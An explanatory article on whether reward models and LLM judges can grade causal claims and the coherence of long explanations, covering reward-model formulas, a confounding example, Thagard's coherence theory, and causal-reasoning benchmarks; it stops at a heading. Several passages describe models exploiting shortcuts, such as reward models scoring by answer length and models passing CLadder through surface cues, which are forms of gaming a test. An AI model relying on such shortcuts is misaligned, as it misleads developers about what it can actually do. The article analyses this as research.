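# Can reward models judge causal claims and the coherence of explanations?

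## What would a reward model need to know to judge a causal explanation?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several finished answers. A language model can score answers too if it is prompted with grading instructions. Both kinds of scorer are judges, meaning learned systems that grade text.

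Many of the answers that judges grade are explanations, which are full of causal claims. A causal claim is a claim that changing one thing would change another, not only that the two occur together. Such a claim can sound right to a reader and still be false. If judges give high scores to plausible causal claims, training will produce more of them. Long explanations are also harder to judge, because two distant passages may contradict each other even though each reads well alone.

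### How an answer gets a score

The most common kind of reward model learns from pairs. Someone compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The ranking can also come from an automatic signal, such as a known right answer, or from another language model, as *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, points out. Developers then fit the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers a and b with scores r, it gives the probability that a wins:

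$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent probability of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that was actually preferred. This penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the end of the text into a single number.

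The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the score as a learned preference signal, which need not be a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. If the people comparing answers tended to prefer confident wrong explanations to cautious right ones, a reward model that fitted their choices well would score the wrong ones higher.

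A process reward model scores each step of an answer. Annotators label every step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the label from the prompt, the earlier steps and the step itself. Developers then combine the step scores, for example by taking the average or the minimum. The choice matters a lot when an explanation has one bad step. If eight steps score 0.95 and the bad one scores 0.20, the average is 0.87 and the minimum is 0.20.

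A language model can be prompted to judge answers without special training. With one influential prompt, written for the chatbot test MT-Bench, the model compares two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then gives a brief explanation before its verdict. With other prompts, the model gives an absolute score, such as 1 to 10, or ranks a whole list of answers. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses both of these variants as baselines.

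More recently, developers have given the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way on medical and scientific questions. Their best version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench than models trained on a judge's direct ratings. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. A criterion such as "rules out other causes" helps only if the judge can tell whether the answer does so.

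### The support-staff example

Suppose a company has 100 senior support staff, who each close 40 tickets a day, and 100 junior support staff, who each close 20. The company gives a writing assistant to 80 seniors and 20 juniors, and the assistant has no effect on anyone's work.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff (40 tickets a day) | 80 | 20 |
| Junior staff (20 tickets a day) | 20 | 80 |
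| Average tickets a day | 36 | 24 |

A manager asks a chatbot whether the assistant works, and the chatbot answers that it lets each person close 12 more tickets a day. The chatbot subtracted correctly, but its conclusion about the assistant's effect is wrong.

The gap of 12 is an association, a difference between people who happen to use the assistant and people who don't. The manager is asking about an intervention, that is, what would happen to ticket counts if the company decided who uses the assistant and changed nothing else. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the formal frameworks for such questions, gives a very similar example, in which people with more education or motivation are more likely to enrol in a job-training programme, and more likely to find good work whether or not they enrol.

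The review gives formulas for both quantities. Write A = 1 for users and A = 0 for non-users, Y for tickets and L for rank:

$$\text{association} = \sum_l E(Y \mid A{=}1, l)\,P(l \mid A{=}1) - \sum_l E(Y \mid A{=}0, l)\,P(l \mid A{=}0)$$

$$\text{causal effect} = \sum_l \left[E(Y \mid A{=}1, l) - E(Y \mid A{=}0, l)\right] P(l)$$

The association is the difference between the average for users, 80 percent of whom are senior, and the average for non-users, 20 percent of whom are senior, which is 36 − 24 = 12. The causal effect is the difference between users and non-users of the same rank, averaged over the whole staff, half of whom are senior: 0.5 × (40 − 40) + 0.5 × (20 − 20) = 0. Seniority is a confounder here, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

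The second formula holds only under three conditions. Within each rank, who gets the assistant must be unrelated to how many tickets that person would close with or without it. Each rank must include both users and non-users. And one person's use of the assistant must not affect how many tickets a colleague closes.

Reverse causation could also produce a similar gap. If managers had given out the assistant as a reward for closing many tickets, high counts would have caused the use of the assistant, and the chatbot's claim would have cause and effect backwards.

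Even the full table is not enough to tell whether the assistant increases the number of tickets closed. Suppose the company had picked the 100 users at random while everyone was still junior. The assistant then helped 80 of them get promoted, while 20 of the non-users were promoted, and senior staff close more tickets because they get an easier queue. Every number in the table would stay the same, but the assistant would now add 12 tickets a day on average by getting users promoted, and a comparison within ranks would hide that effect. This company differs from the original one in how it chose the users and in whether rank came before or after the assistant, and the table includes neither fact.

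There is a general theorem behind this. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) sorts questions into three layers: seeing (what goes with what), doing (what an intervention would bring about) and imagining (what would have happened otherwise). It proves that data from a lower layer, however plentiful, are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. Working out the assistant's effect from ticket counts takes an experiment or some outside knowledge of how the counts came about.

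### Why prose explanations usually have no automatic check

A program can check a sum against the known answer or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a successful training method, relies on such checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that the method fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks, where no program can verify correctness.

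Causal explanations are usually among those tasks, only partly because they can be worded in many ways. In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) describe the difficulty of explaining why a business figure changed. Finding the true cause can take costly expert work and may still leave doubt, since several things change at once and different causes leave similar traces. They argue that using a language model as judge does not remove this difficulty, because the right answer remains ambiguous.

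Automatic checks become possible once someone supplies the causal mechanism. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) uses fully specified causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, so that the answer to each question can be computed. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) presents a checker for causal formulas. The checker accepts a formula that it can derive from the reference answer in under 20 steps, using the rules of probability and of do-calculus. The do-calculus rules relate statements about interventions to statements about observed data. The paper also tries the language model GPT-4o as the judge of whether two formulas are equivalent, and notes that this removes the guarantee that an accepted formula is correct.

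Sun and colleagues use a more realistic setting, a simulator of advertising campaigns. It picks one of twelve scenarios, such as a raised bid, an advertisement people have tired of or no cause, and generates the resulting sales data. A language model must then work out the scenario from the data, and a program compares its answer with the hidden label. On 235 held-out cases, the best model without training on this task, Claude Opus 5, got both the cause and any affected customer segment fully right 69 percent of the time. A much smaller open model improved from 16 to 76 percent after learning from worked examples and then from the automatic reward. This is good evidence that a reliable check helps models find causes. But the reward covers only the label, the segment and the format, so a model could give a muddled account of how the cause worked without being penalized.

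A standard reward model gets only the prompt and the answer, so how well it can judge a causal claim in ordinary prose depends heavily on what the prompt includes. If the manager's question included the table and the rule for handing out the assistant, a capable judge would have grounds to reject the estimate of 12 tickets. With only the averages of 36 and 24, no judge could work out the true effect, but it could still mark the answer down for causal overclaiming, which means stating a causal claim more firmly than the evidence given allows.

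*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) builds a judge on this principle. Language models explain unusual events in data from personal sensors, and the judge sees each explanation alongside the available evidence. It must decide whether the explanation names a cause that the evidence does not support, and it is told not to use outside knowledge to justify a weak explanation. The judge does not need to know the true cause, but it measures only whether the evidence supports an explanation. A judge that follows these rules should therefore fail a correct guess that lacks support and pass a wrong explanation that the evidence supports.

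### A contradiction seven paragraphs apart

Now suppose the chatbot's answer runs to ten paragraphs and reports only the overall averages. The chatbot writes "The company handed out the assistant at random" in the second paragraph and "The assistant went first to senior staff" in the ninth. The manager's question mentions neither point.

Each paragraph reads well alone. The second looks like careful method, because random allocation would justify treating the 12 tickets as an effect. The ninth looks like an ordinary detail about the roll-out, and it is true. Together they form a distant contradiction, two statements far apart in one text that cannot both be true. Nothing else in the answer would alert a reader that the causal claim about the 12 tickets rests on a false premise.

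Judging the causal claim and judging the explanation's coherence require different abilities. For the causal claim, a scorer has to assess whether the evidence supports an effect of the assistant, which requires knowledge of why allocation matters and what else could produce the gap. Explanatory coherence is how well the statements of an explanation fit and support one another across the whole text. To judge it, the scorer has to compare the second and ninth paragraphs and detect that they conflict, which requires no facts about the company.

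A judge can have either ability without the other. Deleting the ninth paragraph would make the answer coherent, but it would still be wrong. Another answer might correctly find no effect but give two different dates for the roll-out. The abilities overlap in one respect, because a scorer that detects both clashes still needs some causal understanding to see that the clash over allocation invalidates the conclusion, while the clash over dates may be a slip.

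The three scoring methods handle this answer differently. An ordinary reward model has all ten paragraphs in its input, but the contradiction lowers the score only if the model learned from its training pairs to penalise contradictions. A process reward model scores the second paragraph before the ninth is in its input, so it has no conflict to detect at that point. When it scores the ninth, it has both paragraphs, but the ninth is true, so a model that learned to predict whether each step is correct has some reason to mark it correct. A developer can tell a prompted judge to look for contradictions, though the MT-Bench prompt doesn't include that instruction.

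### Three meanings of "causal"

In research on judges, "causal" has at least three meanings, and paper titles do not always make clear which one is meant. The support-staff example and the advertising simulator concern causes in the world, meaning what would happen to tickets or sales if somebody changed something.

Other work uses "causality" to mean that one reasoning step follows from another. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, define it as whether each step logically follows from the steps before it. They test judges on mathematics solutions in which they have replaced one sound step with an inconsistent one. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, write of "causal correctness" when they ask whether a reward model checks that the reasoning answers the question. They also work with mathematics, where no event causes another. Such tests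 still have some bearing on causal explanations, because "the assistant adds 12 tickets" does not follow from "users close 12 more tickets". But a judge needs to know about confounding to see that, and a judge skilled at algebra may lack this knowledge.

Other papers study which features of an answer affect its score. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measure how much a reward model's score would change if only one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, were changed. They warn against comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts. If the negative texts also have more typos, the comparison attributes the effect of the typos to sentiment, even when sentiment doesn't affect the reward model's scores. This is the same as the support-staff error, with typos in place of seniority. They instead have a language model rewrite each text to reverse the attribute,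 then rewrite the result to reverse it back, and they compare the two rewrites so that the side effects of rewriting tend to cancel out.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call factuality and relevance "causal attributes" of an answer, and length and formatting "spurious" ones. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) show in *RRM* that if 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data are longer than their rivals, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting words. Developers can make a reward model robust to such irrelevant features, but it could still give full marks to the 12 tickets.

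Two less common uses of "causal" can also mislead. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) calls written reasoning "causally important" when the model's final answer actually depends on it. A "causal language model" is one that generates text from left to right, with each word depending on those before it.

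## Is a coherent explanation more likely to be true?

A judge that cannot check a causal claim against the world can still check, from the text alone, whether the explanation is coherent. This would be very useful if coherent explanations were usually true. Philosophers have broadly found that agreement among statements is good evidence when the statements come from separate sources that each know something about the matter, but the statements in a language model's answer all come from one source.

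### Thagard's theory and the ECHO program

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard published a theory of explanatory coherence, meant to capture how scientists and juries choose between rival hypotheses. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a revised version with seven principles:

- Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P.
- Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
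- Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar things cohere.
- Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
- Contradiction: statements that contradict each other "incohere", meaning that they resist being held together.
- Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
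- Acceptability: whether to accept a statement depends on how it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a few of the relevant observations and most remain unexplained.

The 1989 version did not include competition between explanations. Thagard illustrates competition with two explanations of why the dinosaurs died out, a meteorite collision and a fall in sea level. Both could be true, but scientists generally treat them as rivals.

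Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turn the theory into a problem with a definite answer. The task is to divide the statements into accepted and rejected ones. A link between two coherent statements is satisfied if both land on the same side, and a link between two incoherent ones if they land on opposite sides. Each link has a weight w, and the best division is the one with the highest total weight of satisfied links:

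$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied links } (i,j)} w_{ij}$$

Trying every way to divide the statements into accepted and rejected is infeasible for long texts, because 100 statements can be divided in about 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds it. They also warn that a simple procedure that considers the statements one at a time can give different results depending on their order.

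Thagard's program ECHO finds a good division with a small neural network. Each statement is a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Coherent statements get a link of 0.04 and incoherent ones a link of −0.06. A special evidence unit, fixed at 1, has a link of 0.04 to every observation. The other units start at 0, and in each cycle the program updates them all at once:

$$\text{net}_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i(t)$$

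$$a_j(t+1) = 0.95\,a_j(t) + \begin{cases} \text{net}_j\,(1 - a_j(t)) & \text{if net}_j > 0 \\ \text{net}_j\,(a_j(t) + 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the activations stop changing, ECHO accepts the statements whose activation is above zero. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that the activations settled in fewer than 200 cycles in every case tried, including some from the history of science with more than 150 statements.

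### A small case by hand

Take the two dinosaur hypotheses and two observations. The dinosaurs died out, and rock from that time contains unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and commoner in meteorites. A collision would explain both observations. A fall in sea level would explain only the extinction. With ECHO's weights, some of the sixteen possible divisions score as follows:

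| Accepted | Rejected | W |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, extinction, iridium | Fall in sea level | 0.22 |
| All four statements | None | 0.20 |
| Fall in sea level, extinction, iridium | Collision | 0.18 |
| Extinction, iridium | Both hypotheses | 0.08 |

The winning division gets 0.06 for putting the rival explanations on opposite sides, 0.08 for the two things the collision explains, and 0.08 for the two observations. It leaves only the link between the sea level and the extinction unsatisfied.

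ECHO gives the same result. After one cycle, each observation has an activation of 0.04 and both hypotheses are still at 0. In the second cycle, the collision receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each of the two observations, for a total of 0.0032, and the fall in sea level receives half as much. From then on, each hypothesis lowers the other's activation, and the collision has the stronger effect because it has more support. The network settles with the collision at about 0.51 and the fall in sea level at about −0.17.

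Without the evidence unit, the winning division drops to 0.14 and ties with the opposite division, which accepts the fall in sea level and rejects the collision, the iridium and even the extinction. The same tie occurs in every network without an evidence unit, because swapping the accepted and rejected statements leaves each link as satisfied or unsatisfied as before. So ECHO can't determine which side is true from the links among the statements alone, and has to rely on the observations.

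Thagard and Verbeurgt accept this, but reply that observation and experiment involve causal contact with the world, so a theory that gives observations priority has some claim to lead to truth. That is a reasonable answer for science, but less reassuring for a judge grading a chatbot's answer, since the chatbot may have supplied the observations too. An answer that left out the iridium and invented an observation that only a fall in sea level explains would exactly reverse the result.

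The theory also works with pairs of statements, but some contradictions arise only among three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Jane being taller than Martha, Martha taller than Karen, and Karen taller than Jane. The three can't all be true, though any two can. Thagard says that programs can convert such cases into pairs, but somebody first has to notice the conflict.

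### Why independence matters

The philosopher C. I. Lewis described in 1946 how several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.3, and a source asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after one report:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = 0.46$$

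A second source that is equally good and makes up its own mind raises this further:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8^2}{0.3 \times 0.8^2 + 0.7 \times 0.4^2} = 0.63$$

Ten such reports would raise the probability to 0.998. But if the second source copies the first, its report would agree whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the probability stays at 0.46, and ten copies would leave it there too. If the second source copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability rises to 0.52.

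Agreement among independent sources does not support a hypothesis if each source is as likely to assert it when it is false as when it is true. If each source asserts it with probability 0.4 either way, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.3 stays at 0.3 even when a hundred sources agree. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 proved that, under the usual definitions, agreement among independent witnesses cannot justify belief if no single report has any credibility. Laurence BonJour, a leading defender of coherence, had argued in 1985 that it could.

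Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the proof but disputes the lesson drawn from it. Poston saw an odd shadow in a child's bedroom, and on later days two young children each mentioned a snake while playing. None of these events seemed to mean anything alone, but together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. Poston argues that noticing how the reports fit together can make each one count as evidence, even if none of them had changed anyone's belief beforehand. This seems right about how people come to take evidence seriously, but the example still depends on several observers having been near a real snake.

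The statements in a chatbot's answer are not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of truth than agreement among independent witnesses. Because a language model writes each word with the earlier words as input, a mistake in the second paragraph may well lead it to write later paragraphs that fit the mistake. Coherence may still be slight evidence that an answer is true, since a model that knows a subject can probably give a consistent account of it more easily.

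A contradiction is much stronger evidence of error than coherence is of truth. If two statements cannot both be true, at least one is false. A judge that reliably finds contradictions would therefore help catch bad answers, though an answer without contradictions may still be wrong.

A writer can also make an explanation more coherent by adding to it. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. If a third witness reports that Tweety is a penguin, the report is new evidence, and the larger story may be more probable than the smaller one was. If the writer adds the claim just to make the other two fit, the story is more coherent but contains one more claim that could be false.

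### Can any measure of coherence track truth?

Even with independent and fairly reliable sources, coherence turns out to be an imperfect guide. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that four assumptions cannot all hold:

- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements and their combinations.
- It applies to sets of statements of any size.
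- For any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- The more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

In their model each source reports one statement, and its report depends only on whether that statement is true. All sources have the same reliability r, which is 1 minus the chance of a report when the statement is false divided by the chance when it is true. The source in the calculation above has a reliability of 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the n statements are false. The probability that all are true, once all n reports are in, is

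$$P^* = \frac{a_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} a_i (1-r)^i}$$

Their counterexample compares two sets of three statements that are equally likely to be wholly true at the start:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All true, after reports with r = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All true, after reports with r = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

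Set B is more likely to be true when the sources are good, but set A is when they are mediocre. Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the result depends mainly on the chance that exactly one statement is false, which is lower in set B. Mediocre sources make two mistakes more often, which counts against set B because it has a 0.70 chance of exactly two false statements. A measure of coherence is calculated from the same probabilities in both cases, so it ranks the sets the same way, and that ranking is wrong at one of the two levels of reliability.

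Olsson's 2005 proof requires only two witnesses who say the same thing. It holds fixed only the initial chance that they are reliable, and lets the listener's view of their reliability change as reports come in. Agreement on an improbable claim raises the witnesses' credibility more, but the claim also starts with a lower probability. Olsson shows that for any measure of coherence that is sensitive to how probable the claim was initially, there is some initial chance of reliability at which the less coherent case is more probable.

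Defenders of coherence have several replies. Bovens and Hartmann think the third assumption is the weakest, since for some pairs of sets there may be no fact about which is more coherent. They also show that the problem disappears for sets of just two statements if both sets have the same initial probability of being wholly true. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, discuss ways to deflect both proofs. One reply is to hold more things equal when comparing two sets, but Olsson warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this could make coherence track truth by definition. Olsson also reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures, higher coherence came with higher probability in most cases.

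Stephan Hartmann, one of the two authors of the 2006 proof, has since argued for coherence as a guide. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, argue that it is probably the best guide available when more direct evidence is lacking. For two statements, their measure divides the overlap between them by the overlap they would have if they were unrelated:

$$\frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A \vee B)} \Big/ \frac{P(A)\,P(B)}{P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)}$$

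A score above 1 means that the statements support each other. In one of Hartmann and Trpin's examples, two people may have gone to a party. In one version, both are likely to go, but the second tends to avoid the first. The score is about 0.93, and the chance that both went is 0.54. In the other version, both are unlikely to go, but the second enjoys the first's company. The score rises to about 4.2, and the chance that both went is 0.05. The pair of statements that fits together better is much less probable. Hartmann and Trpin intend this result, since the example is about which reports fit together better, and their claim about truth concerns a general tendency.

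The replies make a fair case for coherence as a rule of thumb, which the impossibility proofs do not rule out. But Hartmann and Trpin, like Bovens and Hartmann, assume that sources are independent and partly reliable. The claims in one model's answer are not independent, and for a judge reading that answer, this is a bigger problem than anything in the proofs.

### Scoring explanations by their form

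Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, tested whether features of this kind can be used to identify the right causal explanation. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. For example, the event might be that a balloon expanded, and the possible causes that somebody blew into it or pricked it. A language model writes an explanation for each option as a chain of if-then steps, with the assumption behind each step. The scoring system, IBE-Eval, then measures five features of each explanation without using the correct answer.

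Consistency is 1 if the conclusion follows logically from the premise p and the explanation E, and 0 otherwise. GPT-3.5 translates the text into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver looks for a proof. Two features measure parsimony, or simplicity. Depth is the number of rules R in the proof, and drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion c:

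$$\text{Depth} = |R| \qquad \text{Drift} = |\text{Noun}_E - (\text{Noun}_p \cup \text{Noun}_c)|$$

What the paper calls coherence is the average strength of the steps. For each step s, a smaller language model estimates how strongly the "if" part supports the "then" part (its entailment score minus its contradiction score):

$$\text{Coherence} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} ES(s_i)$$

This is narrower than explanatory coherence as Thagard means it, because it never compares one step with another. Dalal and colleagues note that the average can also hide a weak step in a long explanation. The last feature is hedging, which another trained model scores in each assumption aᵢ and in the summary S:

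$$\text{Uncertainty} = \sum_i LC(a_i) + LC(S)$$

A linear regression, fitted on a small set of examples, combines the features into one score, and the method picks the explanation with the higher score. The tests used two sets of 500 common-sense questions, COPA and E-CARE, with explanations from GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The ranges below cover all six combinations of question set and model, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

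| Method | Right explanation chosen |
|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 51–55% |
| Depth alone | 53–67% |
| Drift alone | 57–67% |
| Coherence alone | 56–66% |
| Hedging alone | 56–70% |
| All features together | 70–77% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 43–63% |
| People | 90–100% |

Consistency was almost useless because the models could build a valid argument for either option. In one example from the prompt, the question is why a woman banished some children from her property. The preferred answer is that they trampled her garden, and the other is that they hit a ball into her yard. In the explanation for the ball, the woman feels invaded, gets angry and banishes the children, and each step follows easily from the last. The parsimony measures did better because the models tended to defend a wrong option by adding premises until the conclusion followed. On average, depth was 6 percent greater for wrong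 options and drift was 10 percent greater.

The human figures come from two of the paper's authors, who judged a sample of 100 pairs, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the gap between people and the other methods is large. The models are old, so GPT-3.5's results are a poor guide to how well a current judge would do. The finding about consistency probably applies better to current models, because a stronger model should be at least as good at arguing for a wrong answer.

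Hedging may not remain a useful sign of a wrong answer. It worked because these models hedged more when they defended the wrong option, but a model trained against a judge that penalises hedging would learn not to hedge.

The questions are also easier than many real causal questions, because the right answer in COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is the one that people find more plausible. A method can do well on it without separating plausible causes from true ones. On the support-staff question, these features would probably favour the wrong answer. "The assistant adds 12 tickets a day" is short, consistent and confident, while the correct explanation involves seniority, an extra step and some doubt.

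## Can language models tell causation from correlation?

A judge can't reliably tell from an explanation's form whether its causal claim is true, so it also needs to reason about causes. Because judges are built from language models, tests of the models' causal reasoning give some idea of what a judge could check. In most of these tests, the model gets a list of correlations or a set of data and has to work out what causes what.

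### Puzzles made only of correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a collection of more than 200,000 puzzles. Each puzzle contains a list of all the correlations among two to six variables, named by letters, and a statement that no other variables are involved. The model must determine whether a causal claim about two of the variables, such as "A directly causes B", follows from this information.

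A causal claim follows from a set of correlations only if it is true in every causal graph without loops that would produce exactly those correlations. This assumes that no two effects happen to cancel each other out.

Suppose A and C are unrelated, but each correlates with B. A and C would correlate if A caused B and B caused C, or if B caused both. The only possibility left is that A and C both cause B, so "A directly causes B" follows. For example, if two people toss coins and a lamp lights up when either coin shows heads, the coins are unrelated but each correlates with the lamp.

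Now suppose all three variables correlate, but A and C are unrelated among cases with the same value of B. A could cause B, which causes C; the chain could run the other way; or B could cause both A and C. All three graphs produce the same pattern of correlations, so "A directly causes B" does not follow from it. The support-staff example has this form, with the assistant as A, rank as B and tickets as C, so its table could come from a common cause or a chain.

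Only about 15 percent of the claims in the test set follow, so a model that always answers no is right 85 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of valid claims that get a yes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, random guessing scored 20, and answering yes every time would score 26. None of the 17 models tested in 2023 did much better. GPT-4 scored 29, and the best model, the much smaller BART, scored 33.

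Jin and colleagues then trained models on about 206,000 of the puzzles. The best, a version of RoBERTa, scored 95, but its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 68 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. GPT2-Large's score fell from 94 to 32 after the renaming. Neither change affects the right answers, so the models had mostly learned patterns in the wording. Reward models also learn from large sets of labelled examples and could pick up similar patterns.

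### Newer models on Corr2Cause

Models that reason at length before answering do much better, at least when the prompt gives them a method to follow. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested two such models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt described the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the links between variables that are unrelated or become unrelated once others are held fixed. It then identifies common effects and works out the directions of as many of the remaining links as it can. In a second version, the model did each stage in a separate prompt, and a program passed the results from one stage to the next.

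In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) gave Qwen3-32B much less guidance. They first asked it for just a yes or no, then had it write out a graph of the correlations before answering.

The last two columns below show each model's detection rate and false alarm rate as a judge that must reject claims that do not follow. Both rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

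| Model and method | F1 | Invalid claims rejected | Valid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes every time | 26 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29 | 68% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B, asked directly | 33 | 87% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, graph first | 48 | 81% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 65 | 87% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1, separate stages | 80 | 94% | 12% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66 | 95% | 37% |
| o3-mini, separate stages | 84 | 99% | 22% |

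With the work split into separate stages, o3-mini would be a strict but useful judge of these puzzles. It would catch nearly every invalid claim but wrongly reject about a fifth of the valid ones. Splitting the work improved both rates for both reasoning models. Writing out a graph made Qwen3 accept many more valid claims, but also more invalid ones.

One set of results doesn't fit this picture. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports an F1 of only 34 for GLM-5.1, a newer reasoning model, when it was asked directly. The score rose to 93 when the model answered only small questions, such as whether D would change if somebody set the value of A, and a program used the answers to choose among candidate graphs. GLM-5.1's direct score may be lower than o3-mini's 66 partly because o3-mini's prompts included the algorithm.

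The paper also gives two different accuracies, 97.1 and 94.1 percent, for what appears to be the same GLM-5.1 result. In Corr2Cause, a chain and a common cause get the same answer because nobody can distinguish them using the correlations, but the paper motivates its proof that ordinary training cannot solve the task by claiming that they need opposite answers. The 2025 results are better evidence of what reasoning models can do.

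### High scores on CLadder

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) separates causal discovery, which Corr2Cause tests, from causal effect reasoning, working out what a change would do when the causal graph is already known. CLadder, a second test from 2023, covers effect reasoning with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across all three layers of causal reasoning (seeing, doing and imagining). According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program creates each question by starting with a causal graph and a query, computing the answer, and using a template to put the problem into ordinary language.

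Scores have risen quickly. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), GPT-4 got 70 percent right with step-by-step prompting, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both got 92 percent on a sample of 100 questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and found that current reasoning models regularly score above 90 percent.

But Clarke and colleagues also show that a model can do well on CLadder without reasoning about causes. Many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without an action, then ask whether the action makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, got 87 percent right using superficial features of the text.

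They then removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points across five leading models. When they removed numbers needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above guessing. But on one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when they only deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On CounterBench, a similar test from another team, leading models scored between 49 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing.

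Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned the shortcuts. Their experiments make a strong case that a high score is not evidence of causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models lack it. A good reasoner who wasn't given the graph might also compare the two remaining numbers and would usually be right. The CounterBench result is also hard to interpret, because the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79 percent on CounterBench.

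The shortcut is a problem for a judge because a judge that had learned to compare two numbers and ignore the causal graph would approve the chatbot's claim about the 12 tickets.

### Traps in raw data

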